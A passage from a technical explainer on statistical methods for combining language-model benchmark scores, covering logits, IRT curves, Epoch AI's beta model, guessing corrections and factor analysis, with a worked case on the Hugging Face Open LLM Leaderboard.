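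The extra spread at the ends is mostly noise if the benchmark is short. Even with 1,000 questions, random variation in which ones suit a language model gives the logit a standard error of about 0.06 at a score of 50 per cent, 0.23 at 98 per cent and 0.45 at 99.5 per cent. Factor analysis of logits does not account for these differences. Federiakin notes that it assigns the same standard error to every language model's ability, whereas IRT usually assigns larger standard errors to very strong and very weak models.

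Samejima (1983) handles exact zeros in a more principled way in *A General Model for the Homogeneous Case of the Continuous Response*. She calls a situation "open" if the extreme scores have zero probability and "closed" if they have a nonzero probability. Her example is a puzzle scored by speed. With a time limit, everyone who is too slow gets the same lowest score, while the other scores remain continuous.

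Her generalised version gives the step from zero to any positive score a separate difficulty. In one of her examples that difficulty is −2 and the slope is 1, so a test-taker of ability −2 scores exactly zero half the time and one of ability 0 does so about 2 per cent of the time. Scores on a very hard maths benchmark also include exact zeros, because many language models solve nothing on it. Clipping replaces those zeros with small positive values so that the scores fit a model for the open interval.

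### Fitting an S-shaped curve to raw scores

The second approach leaves the scores unchanged and fits an S-shaped curve to them. Ho and colleagues reason that a benchmark score should rise roughly linearly with capability unless the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard, and that the transitions between these ranges should be gradual. They therefore apply the two-parameter logistic curve to whole benchmarks, with slope × (capability − difficulty) in place of a(θ − b).

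The program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between actual and expected scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. It can use scores of exactly 0 or 100 per cent because it doesn't take their logits, which would be infinite.

Least squares measures errors in points, so a miss of 1.5 points counts equally at every level. A prediction of 2 per cent for a language model that scores 0.5 gives a squared error 278 times smaller than a prediction of 75 for one that scores 50. The curve is also nearly flat at its ends, so a large change in capability there barely changes the expected score. Results near 0 or 100 per cent therefore have little influence on the capability estimate. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and GPT-2, which would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2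 is much better.

The flat part of the curve also makes a benchmark's difficulty hard to estimate. Suppose every language model tested so far has a capability near 0 and scores about 2 per cent on a new benchmark. A difficulty of 3.9 with a slope of 1 predicts that score, and so does a difficulty of 7.8 with a slope of 0.5. Only higher scores can distinguish the two. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

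### The beta distribution

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index describes a newer version that keeps the logistic curve but changes the treatment of error. It assumes that scores scatter around the curve according to a beta distribution, which covers only the range between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score from the curve, the standard deviation is:

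2 × σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

σ_b is the standard deviation of the score on benchmark b for a language model expected to score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates it separately for each benchmark because some give noisier results than others. If σ_b = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50 per cent, 6 points at 90 per cent and 2 points at 99 per cent.

The two parameters of the beta distribution here are μφ and (1 − μ)φ, with φ = (1 − 4σ_b²)/(4σ_b²). For σ_b = 0.1, φ is 24, so the parameters are 12 and 12 at an expected score of 50 per cent, and 21.6 and 2.4 at 90 per cent. The variance is μ(1 − μ)/(φ + 1), which gives the standard deviation above. A score on n independent questions has variance μ(1 − μ)/n, so a σ_b of 0.1 means as much scatter as on a test with only 25 questions. Most benchmarks are far longer, so the extra scatter must come from skill particular to the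 benchmark and differences in how people ran the tests.

The slope is easiest to interpret through Epoch AI's comparison of WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, whose scale puts GPT-5 at 150.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
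| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates language models better than WeirdML does when their capabilities are close to 145, but WeirdML, like the spread-out benchmark in the previous section, is better at separating models far above that level.

A beta distribution of this kind cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI clips scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before fitting. The choice of bounds matters because the likelihood depends on the logit of the score, as in factor analysis. Unlike factor analysis, the beta model multiplies the logit's effect on the capability estimate by μ(1 − μ), which is small when the expected score μ is near 0 or 1. Least squares applies the same multiplier to the raw score instead of its logit.

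The next table compares how much two changes in a score affect the capability estimate, assuming equal slopes and equal noise. The units differ between rows, so only the ratios are comparable.

| Method | From 0.5% to 2%, where 2% is expected | From 50% to 75%, where 50% is expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis of logits | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Beta distribution | 0.027 | 0.275 | 0.10 |
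| Least squares on raw scores | 0.0003 | 0.0625 | 0.005 |

The beta version falls between the other two, which seems about right for a score based on a handful of correct answers. It reacts more strongly when a very low score is unexpected. If the curve predicts 10 per cent, the step from no correct answers to one in 200 influences the capability estimate about half as much as the step from 50 to 75 per cent. If Epoch AI clipped at 0.0001 instead of 0.001, that one correct answer would have more influence than the 25-point step. Formatting errors that make a language model fail a benchmark could therefore lower its estimated capability considerably.

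Epoch AI limits the effect of extreme scores by including a language model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. It keeps all the scores of the models that qualify, including those outside this range.

### Correcting for guessing

All these curves start at zero, but a language model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores about 25 per cent. Ho and colleagues mention this guessing floor in a footnote but leave it out of their main equation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares two ways of dealing with it.

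One approach is to subtract the chance level before fitting. Kearns attributes this to Owen's 2024 study of how benchmark scores grow with the scale of language models, which adds an offset to compensate for the changed range. In the form Kearns gives, the fitted curve still spans 100 percentage points, although a four-option benchmark leaves only 75 between chance and a perfect score. Dividing the difference by the remaining range corrects this, so a score of 40 per cent becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20 per cent.

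Kearns prefers to put the floor inside the curve, as IRT's three-parameter logistic does for single items:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance level. The expected scores are the same as when c is subtracted and the result divided by 1 − c, but a least-squares fit to several benchmarks can differ. For a four-option benchmark, dividing by 0.75 enlarges every error by a third. Compared with no rescaling, that benchmark then counts for 78 per cent more in the sum of squares, and a two-option benchmark counts for four times as much.

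For factor analysis, one can solve the three-parameter curve for ability, which replaces the ordinary logit with log((score − c)/(1 − score)). The correction matters most for weak language models:

| Score on a four-option benchmark | Ordinary logit | Logit corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | −1.05 | −4.30 |
| 28% | −0.94 | −3.18 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.69 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 3.60 |

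Without a correction for guessing, a language model that guesses on every four-option question looks like one that knows a quarter of the answers. The correction moves the score at which the logit reaches minus infinity from 0 to 25 per cent, where weak models cluster. The two points between 26 and 28 per cent then span 1.13 logits instead of 0.10. On 1,000 questions, a pure guesser's score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a gap of that size between two weak models may be due to chance. About half of all pure guessers score at or below 25 per cent and have no corrected logit, so the analyst must clip their scores or leave them out.

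Kearns applied the corrected logits to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The subtasks have between 2 and 19 answer options, so the chance level ranges from 50 to 5 per cent, and a single correction would be wrong for most of them. A five-factor model fitted the transformed scores better than the raw ones (RMSEA 0.062 versus 0.088).

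That supports a curved relationship between ability and score, though not conclusively. Kearns warns that the transformation changes the baseline against which fit is measured. The logit and the guessing correction were also introduced together, so it is unclear from the comparison which of them helped. Finally, applying a curve for one question to a whole subtask assumes that all its questions are equally hard.

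### Continuous scores and single answers together

Some tasks produce a continuous score for each item. Researchers usually grade a translation, for instance, from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference text. *Toward a unified framework for data-efficient evaluation of large language models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGO-IRT, a statistical model that handles both such scores and right-or-wrong answers. The logit of a continuous score is normally distributed with mean aθ − b and a standard deviation specific to the item. For a right-or-wrong item, the probability of a correct answer is the logistic function of aθ − b.

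The continuous part of Liao and colleagues' model has the same form as the logit equation derived above from Samejima's work, although they present it as new. Their contribution is to combine both kinds of item under one shared ability, made up of a general component and an adjustment for each benchmark. As the noise in the continuous scores shrinks to zero, the score approaches the logistic curve, so θ means the same for both kinds of item. A leaderboard could in principle use such a statistical model to combine published averages with single answers where those exist.

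They tested how stable the rankings are on XSum, a summarisation benchmark, and WMT20, a translation benchmark. They treated five of 70 language models as newcomers, estimated the item parameters from the other 65, and compared each newcomer's rank with its rank when all 70 were fitted together. On 50 random subsets of 100 XSum items, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank was off by 1.2 places on average, compared with 8.4 when models were ranked by their plain average scores. The errors shrank by similar amounts for three other newcomers.

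The exception was Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the five, whose rank was off by 5.4 places under LEGO-IRT and 2.0 under plain averages. On WMT20, its rank was off by 1.8 places under LEGO-IRT and 0.9 under plain averages. One language model is weak evidence, and its rank varied less from subset to subset under LEGO-IRT. Still, the logit magnifies differences between scores near the floor, so it would be expected to do harm when a weak system's scores fall there.

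### How the choice changes the ranking

Take two strong language models, E and F, and two benchmarks with slopes of 1. The easy benchmark has a difficulty of −3 and the hard one a difficulty of 0. E scores 99.5 per cent on the easy benchmark and 70 on the hard one, while F scores 98 and 78. With the slopes and difficulties held fixed and equal noise on both benchmarks, the best-fitting abilities are:

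| Method | E | F | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1.57 | 1.08 | E |
| Beta distribution, σ_b = 0.1 | 0.83 | 1.06 | F |
| Least squares on raw scores | 0.85 | 1.26 | F |

Logits rank E first because it made a quarter as many mistakes on the easy benchmark. Least squares gives that benchmark almost no weight, so it ranks F first based on the hard one. The beta version also ranks F first, but by a smaller margin. The methods also disagree when scores are close to zero. If one weak language model scores 0.5 per cent on a very hard benchmark and 30 per cent on an easier one, and another scores 2 and 22 per cent, logits rank the second model higher, while the other methods rank the first higher.

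E's lead over F may reflect faulty answer keys rather than greater ability. On 1,000 questions, E got 5 wrong and F got 20, a larger difference than luck would readily explain. But if 2 per cent of the answer keys are wrong, F's 98 per cent is already the best score possible through knowledge alone, and the faulty keys may have been in E's training data. Neither Ho and colleagues' curve nor Epoch AI's has a ceiling parameter to allow for this, but both methods give such differences much less weight than logits do.

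Between 20 and 80 per cent, the logit is close to a straight line, so the methods tend to rank language models in the same order unless two are nearly tied. An analyst ranking the strongest systems therefore gains more from adding benchmarks on which they score in that range than from refining the treatment of scores near 100 per cent.

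## Extracting common variance and scoring each language model

Once the scores are on a suitable scale, raw or logit, a factor analysis first estimates the loadings from how the benchmarks vary together across all the language models. It then uses the loadings to combine each language model's scores into a factor score, which estimates where that language model stands on a factor.

### Splitting the covariance matrix

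Extraction starts from the covariance matrix S, a square table with a row and a column for each benchmark. The diagonal holds the variances, and every other cell holds the covariance of two benchmarks, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. In the running example, science and maths correlate at 0.76 and have standard deviations of 6.8 and 12.5 points, so their covariance is about 65. If the scores are standardised, S is the correlation matrix.

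Factor analysis looks for a simpler matrix that comes close to S. In Federiakin's notation:

S ≈ ΛΞΛᵀ + Ψ

Λ (lambda) holds the loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor, and Λᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Ξ (xi) holds the correlations between factors. Ψ (psi) has the unique variances on its diagonal and any residual covariances off it. With a single factor, Ξ is just the number 1, and each cell of ΛΞΛᵀ is the product of two loadings. The loadings 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 reproduce the correlation matrix like this, with the unique variances as the second term on the diagonal:

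| | Science | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.9025 + 0.0975 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Maths | 0.76 | 0.64 + 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Reading | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.36 + 0.64 |

PCA has no counterpart to Ψ, so Kearns objects to "observational scaling laws", a method that condenses benchmark scores with PCA and predicts performance on new tasks from the components. In his view, the method ignores measurement error, so the capabilities it extracts fit the observed benchmarks too closely.

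The usual way to estimate the parameters is maximum likelihood. A program tries out loadings and unique variances, computes the matrix Σ (sigma) that they imply, and searches for the smallest value of

F = log|Σ| + trace(SΣ⁻¹) − log|S| − P

where P is the number of benchmarks, |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. F is zero when Σ equals S. The formula assumes normally distributed scores. Federiakin allows for departures from normality with a robust version, which leaves the loadings alone and adjusts their standard errors and the test of fit.

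### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

Exploratory analysis lets every benchmark load on every factor, and the analyst chooses only the number of factors. In confirmatory analysis, the analyst fixes part of the structure in advance, for instance by setting a maths benchmark's loading on a safety factor to zero, and then tests whether the restricted model still reproduces S. Federiakin notes that exploratory analysis tends to reproduce S more closely, but that psychometricians generally prefer confirmatory analysis when much depends on the result.

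The software cannot check whether an analysis is truly confirmatory. An analyst who finds a structure by exploring and then "confirms" it on the same language models has tested very little. Testing the structure properly requires other language models, preferably ones that are not variants of the first set.

### How many factors to keep

In a hypothetical set of six benchmarks, three test knowledge and three test maths. Benchmarks of the same kind correlate at 0.685 and benchmarks of different kinds at 0.44. Most rules for choosing the number of factors start from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one principal component, and they add up to the number of benchmarks. In this example, the eigenvalues are 3.69, 1.05 and four of 0.315.

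The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single standardised benchmark. It keeps two factors here, though the second has an eigenvalue of only 1.05. The fictional Tom Swift used this rule on his metal boxes. Costello and Osborne report a broad consensus that it is among the least accurate ways to choose the number of factors. One reason is that chance pushes some eigenvalues above 1 even when the benchmarks have nothing in common.

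A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst keeps the factors that come before the curve flattens. This method also suggests two factors, since the last four eigenvalues are equal. But the steepest drop comes after the first eigenvalue, so another analyst might keep only one factor.

Parallel analysis accounts for chance by comparing the real table with many random tables of the same size whose columns are unrelated. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding random one. With 100 language models and six benchmarks, the second random eigenvalue averages about 1.2, so the analyst keeps only one factor. With 4,000 language models, it averages about 1.03, so the analyst keeps both. But if those 4,000 are variants of a hundred or so base systems, the stricter threshold of about 1.2 may be fairer.

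The best-fitting single factor, by least squares, has a loading of 0.73 on all six benchmarks, which implies a correlation of 0.54 between every pair. This understates the correlations within each group by 0.15 and overstates those between the groups by 0.10. A pattern this regular suggests a second factor, even where parallel analysis would retain only one.

### Rotation and the share of variance

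With two or more factors, the data do not determine the loadings uniquely. Both solutions below reproduce the correlations of 0.685 and 0.44 exactly.

| | Factor 1, unrotated | Factor 2, unrotated | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knowledge benchmark | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Each maths benchmark | 0.75 | −0.35 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Share of total variance | 56% | 12% | 34% | 34% |

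A benchmark's loadings are like its coordinates on a map, and rotation turns the axes without moving the benchmarks. The unrotated solution puts as much variance as possible on its first factor, which looks like general ability, and its second factor contrasts knowledge with maths. Turning the axes 45 degrees gives a knowledge factor and a maths factor of equal importance. Analysts usually rotate because factors are easier to interpret when each benchmark loads mainly on one of them.

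The two factors together explain 68.5 per cent of the variance with or without rotation, but rotation reduces the first factor's share from 56 to 34 per cent. That share is therefore hard to interpret unless a report states whether the factors were rotated. Rotation also changes how the models rank on the first factor, because the unrotated factor weights all six benchmarks similarly, whereas the rotated one mostly reflects knowledge.

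Some rotations, called oblique, also allow the factors to correlate. In this example, each benchmark could then load at 0.83 on its own factor and at zero on the other, and the factors would correlate at 0.64. Taken alone, each factor would account for 48 per cent of the variance. The two shares add up to 97 per cent, more than the 68.5 per cent the factors explain together, because the sum counts their overlap twice.

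### Checking the fit

Multiplying F by N − 1, where N is the number of language models, gives the chi-square statistic. If the statistical model is exactly right, chi-square should be close to the degrees of freedom (df), the number of distinct entries in S minus the number of estimated parameters. Six benchmarks have 21 variances and covariances, and a one-factor model has six loadings and six unique variances, which leaves 9 degrees of freedom. With thousands of language models, chi-square rejects almost any statistical model, including ones whose errors are too small to matter. Analysts therefore rely more on four indices:

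| Index | Formula or definition | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))) | below 0.08 | below 0.05 |
| SRMR | typical gap between observed and implied correlations | below 0.08 | below 0.05 |
| CFI | 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ₀² − df₀) | above 0.90 | above 0.95 |
| TLI | 1 − (χ²/df − 1) / (χ₀²/df₀ − 1) | above 0.90 | above 0.95 |

The subscript 0 marks a baseline in which no two benchmarks are related. The cut-offs are Federiakin's, and other authors use slightly different ones.

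In *Thinking twice about sum scores*, McNeish and Wolf (2020) analyse six cognitive tests that 301 American pupils took in the 1930s, three of verbal skill and three of speed. A one-factor model has a chi-square of 115.37 on 9 degrees of freedom, which gives an RMSEA of √(106.37 / (9 × 300)), or 0.20. The RMSEA, the CFI of 0.81 and the SRMR of 0.11 all indicate poor fit. With separate verbal and speed factors, the three indices improve to 0.05, 0.99 and 0.03. Many researchers would have seen no problem with combining the six tests, because their coefficient alpha, the most popular measure of reliability, was a respectable 0.72.

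McNeish and Wolf also warn that the cut-offs are imprecise, since the indices depend on the size of the loadings, among other things. Suppose that six benchmarks measure two factors, three benchmarks each, and that the factors correlate at 0.9. An analyst with an unlimited supply of language models wrongly fits a single factor:

| Index | All loadings 0.5 | All loadings 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | 0.02 | 0.19 |
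| SRMR | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| CFI | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| TLI | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The mistake is the same in both columns, but the RMSEA is excellent in one and very poor in the other because high loadings leave little unique variance to obscure the misfit. Benchmark averages often have high loadings, so a poor RMSEA on a leaderboard can come from factors that are almost indistinguishable.

The SRMR, by contrast, can be low even when the model explains one pair of benchmarks badly, because it averages over all pairs. With 20 benchmarks, a single residual correlation of 0.4 produces an SRMR of only 0.03 if everything else fits. The CFI and TLI measure improvement over a baseline model that fits very poorly when benchmarks correlate strongly, so good values are easier to reach. No fit index can show what a factor represents.

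If the fit is poor, the software can list modification indices, which estimate how much chi-square would fall if the analyst freed one more parameter, such as a residual covariance. A fall of more than 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level for a single change planned in advance. This threshold does not apply when the analyst works down the list until the fit looks good, and with thousands of language models even trivial residuals produce falls larger than 3.84. A residual covariance is easier to defend when the analyst can name its cause, such as two benchmarks sharing questions or an answer format.

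### From loadings to a factor score

With one factor and standardised scores, the formula for the factor score takes a few lines to derive. Let xᵢ be a language model's score on benchmark i, λᵢ the loading of that benchmark, and θ the unknown factor value. Across language models, θ has mean 0 and variance 1. For a given θ, the score xᵢ has mean λᵢθ and variance 1 − λᵢ². The most probable θ is the one that minimises

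½ Σ (xᵢ − λᵢθ)² / (1 − λᵢ²) + ½ θ²

where Σ now means a sum over the benchmarks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − λᵢθ) / (1 − λᵢ²) = θ

and solving for θ gives the factor score:

θ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢλᵢ), with wᵢ = λᵢ / (1 − λᵢ²)

Each benchmark's weight is thus its loading divided by its unique variance. Take two new language models, G and H, with these standardised scores:

| Benchmark | Loading | Weight | Share of weight | G | H |
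|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.95 | 9.74 | 76% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Maths | 0.80 | 2.22 | 17% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Reading | 0.60 | 0.94 | 7% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

G has the better average, 1.0 against 0.8. The denominator of the formula is 1 + 9.26 + 1.78 + 0.56 = 12.60, so the factor scores are:

- G: (9.74 × 0.5 + 2.22 × 1.0 + 0.94 × 1.5) / 12.60 = 0.67
- H: (9.74 × 1.2 + 2.22 × 0.7 + 0.94 × 0.5) / 12.60 = 1.09

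H now leads, because science has three quarters of the weight. The standard error of each score is the square root of 1/12.60, or 0.28. (Federiakin presents two formulas for the squared standard error as equivalent, but the first has a minus sign that should be a plus, and as printed it would give a negative variance here.) H's lead of 0.41 has a standard error of 0.40, so the chance that H is really higher on the factor is only about 85 per cent.

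Even that figure assumes the loadings are exactly right. The weight rises steeply as a loading approaches 1, so small errors in high loadings have large effects. If science loaded at 0.90 instead of 0.95, its share of the weight would drop from 76 to 60 per cent and H's lead would shrink to 0.23. If science loaded below about 0.81, G would be ahead again.

A loading of 0.95 is also hard to estimate precisely. With three benchmarks, its square is 0.76 × 0.57 / 0.48. If chance lowered the correlation between maths and reading from 0.48 to 0.43, the squared loading would exceed 1 and science would have negative unique variance, an impossible result known as a Heywood case. This would not be unusual with 100 language models, because the correlation between maths and reading then has a standard error of about 0.08.

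Residual covariances also change the weights. When a leaderboard reports maths as two halves, as in the earlier example, the formula above gives each half the full weight of 2.22, so maths counts twice. Once the analyst includes the residual covariance of 0.33, their combined weight is 2.32, only slightly more than that of the undivided benchmark.

### Real skill in the "noise"

On long, well-marked benchmarks, the unique variance is largely real skill, although Federiakin describes factor scores as "filtered out of noise". The reading score expected from G's factor score is 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40, but G scored 1.5. G is excellent at reading, but this doesn't help its factor score because few of the skills involved carry over to science and maths.

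For the same reason, the standard error of 0.28 reflects how precisely these three benchmarks measure what they have in common, not how much a factor score would change if someone ran the benchmarks again. If the benchmarks are long, rerunning them would barely change the score. Adding another benchmark with a high loading would reduce the standard error, but adding a thousand more reading questions would hardly affect it.

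### Omega and the precision of a factor score

Federiakin measures reliability with omega, the share of the variance of an equally weighted sum that comes from the common factor:

ω = (sum of the loadings)² / (variance of the sum)

The loadings in the running example add up to 2.35. The variance of the summed standardized scores is the total of all nine cells in the correlation matrix, 6.62. Omega is therefore 2.35² / 6.62 = 0.83.

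Omega describes the reliability of the plain sum, so it is the wrong figure to report beside factor scores, which use different weights. The reliability of the factor scores, called coefficient H, is 11.60 / 12.60 = 0.92. Estimating the factor from the plain average gives a standard error of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for the factor score. The gap in reliability was wider in McNeish and Wolf's one-factor analysis of the pupils' tests, where alpha was 0.72 and coefficient H was 0.87, because the loadings ranged from 0.17 to 0.85.

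Omega and coefficient H both count skill specific to one benchmark as if it were error. The psychologists Keith Widaman and William Revelle found an omega of 0.70 for the pupils' three speed tests. When they instead used the known reliability of each test, which counts test-specific skill as real, the reliability of the total rose to 0.96.

Three benchmarks give three scores for each language model, but the statistical model has four unknowns for each: the factor value and three residuals. Many different sets of factor values therefore fit the same scores and loadings, a further limit that psychometricians call factor indeterminacy. The lowest possible correlation between two such sets is twice the reliability of the factor score, minus 1, which is 0.84 in this example. Testing more language models would not raise this minimum.

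Indeterminacy is also why there are several formulas for factor scores. The one derived above pulls each estimate towards the mean of zero. Bartlett's method avoids this by leaving out the 1 in the denominator, which gives 0.73 for G and 1.18 for H. With a single factor, the two methods always produce the same ranking if every language model was tested on the same benchmarks.

### The dispute over sum scores

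If G has the higher average and H the higher factor score, whoever runs the leaderboard has to choose which score to rank by. Psychologists have argued about the same choice since McNeish and Wolf claimed that a plain sum assumes equal loadings and equal unique variances. Their evidence is that scores from a factor model with those constraints correlate perfectly with the sum.

In McNeish and Wolf's most striking example, two pupils had the same total test score of 28 but scored 1.43 and −0.88 on a single factor. The first had done well on the verbal tests, which had high loadings, and the second on the speed tests, which had low ones. Widaman and Revelle rightly reply that one factor fits these data so badly that neither the total nor the factor score has a sensible interpretation. When McNeish and Wolf used separate verbal and speed factors, the totals for each group of tests accounted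 for 99 and 96 per cent of the variance in the factor scores. The total and the single factor score disagreed so much mainly because each combined two abilities into one number, and the factor score gave speed almost no weight.

The two sides also disagree about how to read small differences. McNeish and Wolf compared the speed of pupils at two schools. The gap was 0.28 standard deviations with sum scores, which was statistically significant, and 0.26 and 0.34 with two factor-based methods, neither of which was. McNeish and Wolf treat these as different conclusions, whereas Widaman and Revelle see three estimates of much the same effect. In *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time* (2024), Widaman and Revelle accuse McNeish of misrepresenting several of their claims.

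Klaas Sijtsma, Jules Ellis and Denny Borsboom defended the sum score on other grounds in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*. For right-or-wrong items that measure one ability, people with higher totals have higher ability on average, whatever the exact shape of the rising response curves. Totals can also correlate better with true ability than estimated abilities do. In a simulation with 500 test-takers and ten items, both correlated with true ability at about 0.79 when the fitted curves had the right shape. When the shape was wrong, the correlation was 0.90 for the total and 0.82 for the estimated ability. The simulation included cases chosen to favour the sum, so it shows only that the total can do better.

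McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, accepts the mathematics but points out that it applies to group averages, not individuals, and that the ordering quickly fails when a test measures several abilities. G and H illustrate the first point. Language models with G's average of 1.0 have a mean factor value of 1.06, and those with H's average of 0.8 have a mean of 0.85, so the average orders the two groups correctly. But G's own profile of scores gives it an estimate of 0.67 and H's gives it 1.09, reversing the order.

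McNeish also disputes an old argument that equal weights lose little accuracy. The argument comes from regression and assumes uncorrelated predictors with weights in a limited range, assumptions that factor models often violate. In the running example, the loss is modest, with equal weights lowering the correlation with the factor from 0.96 to 0.91.

Robert Mislevy, who also replied, regards the sum score as part of an intuitive test theory that suits first impressions but fails in more demanding work. Braun and Mislevy (2004), in *Intuitive test theory*, compare this theory to intuitive physics, which is good enough for playing fetch with a dog but not for building a skyscraper. They say intuitive test theory works reasonably well for a Friday maths quiz.

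In their rejoinder, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom say they like both kinds of score. They agree that in many cases a researcher should first show that an IRT model fits, but they don't think the researcher must then report the latent-variable score. Equal weights are easier to explain, and test-takers may reasonably object to weights that nobody could have told them beforehand. Many decisions are also too coarse for the extra precision to matter. They recommend latent variables for adaptive tests and for comparing people who took different versions of a test.

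### When equal weights are preferable

Several of these arguments also apply to leaderboards. Equal weights are safer when there are few language models, because the estimated loadings are then unreliable and factor scores magnify the errors in the highest ones. Equal weights also do little harm when the loadings are similar. And they stay the same when new language models are added, whereas re-estimating the loadings can change the ranking of two models whose own scores have not changed.

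Weights can also affect behaviour. Sijtsma and colleagues warn that telling examinees which items count most could make the weights invalid. Developers who knew that science had 76 per cent of the weight in a ranking would have a strong reason to train for that benchmark. If science scores then rose without a matching rise in maths and reading, the loading that justified the weight would fall.

The choice of score depends mainly on the purpose of the ranking. Someone who needs a language model equally for science, maths and reading has good reason to use the plain average of the standardised scores, on which G scores higher. This average is an index, like a stock market index, and doesn't require a common factor. *The Sum Score Model* (Schuberth, Schamberger and colleagues, 2025) shows how to specify and test such equally weighted composites within structural equation models. The factor score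 is better for measuring what the three benchmarks share, provided that one factor fits and the loadings are well estimated.

Separate scores may predict a specific outcome better than a combined score. McNeish cites a study of how well a depression questionnaire predicted suicidal thoughts. The total score explained 20 per cent of the variance, and the separate items explained 38 per cent. Someone choosing a language model for contract review could also learn more from the separate benchmark scores, given enough data on past performance to estimate how much each one matters.

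## A worked case: the Hugging Face leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable language models, ran two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each version ranked language models by their plain average over six benchmarks. In a paper published in January 2025, Federiakin fitted a one-factor model to each version's table, downloaded on 30 November 2024, and compared the factor scores with the averages. His results describe the open language models of 2023 and 2024. The leaderboard never included closed systems.

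The analysis covered 3,792 language models for version 1 and 1,543 for version 2. According to Hugging Face's *FAQ*, the same model can appear several times, at different numerical precisions or as different uploads, and some entries are merges of others. The published standard errors were calculated as if all entries were independent, so they are probably too small.

### Version 1: a factor that is nearly one benchmark

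Federiakin's method section describes factor analysis of logits, but the results for version 1 (his Study 1) are on the percentage scale. These percentages include no correction for guessing, as the leaderboard's staff confirmed to Abulaphia, in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*

| Benchmark | Content | Mean score | Loading | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 54% | 0.997 | 0.5% |
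| WinoGrande | Common sense within a sentence | 72% | 0.957 | 8.3% |
| HellaSwag | Common-sense inferences | 74% | 0.932 | 13.2% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 52% | 0.918 | 15.6% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 30% | 0.740 | 45.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 50% | 0.652 | 57.5% |

All the loadings are positive and most are very high, yet a one-factor model fits badly. The SRMR of 0.054 is acceptable, but the RMSEA is 0.304, nearly four times the limit of 0.08. As the previous section showed, high loadings inflate the RMSEA, while the SRMR can be low even when the model explains the correlation between two benchmarks badly.

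Federiakin then improved the fit with what he calls a greedy algorithm, repeatedly adding the residual covariance that would help most and refitting the statistical model. The first addition was a negative link between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA (a residual correlation of −0.56), and the second was a positive link between MMLU and GSM8K (0.40). Together they lowered the RMSEA to 0.209, which is still poor. The third addition, a link between ARC and WinoGrande, produced a Heywood case, with a negative residual variance for ARC, so he went back to the version with two links.

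The first fit already showed signs of a problem with ARC. Its residual variance is 1.02 squared percentage points with a standard error of 0.74, so the true value could be zero. Federiakin gives ARC's length as 2,590 questions. At a score of 54 per cent, luck in which questions suit a language model could account for up to 0.96 of the 1.02. That leaves almost no variance for any skill specific to school science, which is hard to believe of a science test. More likely, the fitted factor is in effect just what ARC measures.

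Federiakin explains the negative link by a conflict between vaguely defined common sense and factual accuracy, so that a language model good at HellaSwag might do worse on TruthfulQA. By his own estimates, though, language models that do well on HellaSwag still tend to do well on TruthfulQA, only less reliably than the single factor predicts. The two loadings predict a correlation of about 0.61 between the benchmarks, and the residual link reduces it to about 0.46.

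Leaked questions and faulty grading may also have affected the scores. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which announced version 2, reports that some developers had included GSM8K and TruthfulQA in their fine-tuning data. Training on TruthfulQA would raise a model's score on that benchmark without raising its HellaSwag score. On GSM8K, the grading software also treated a colon as the end of an answer, which cut off the answers of wordy models. Some scored zero on GSM8K and then did well on version 2's much harder maths benchmark. Part of GSM8K's 45 per cent unique variance may come from these two problems. The second link is easier to accept, since MMLU contains science and maths questions that plausibly require some of the same skills as GSM8K.

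### Version 2, with and without a correction for guessing

Hugging Face launched version 2 in June 2024 because language models had reached human level on several of the old benchmarks. Its six replacements were:

- IFEval, instructions that a program can check, such as using a given word a set number of times
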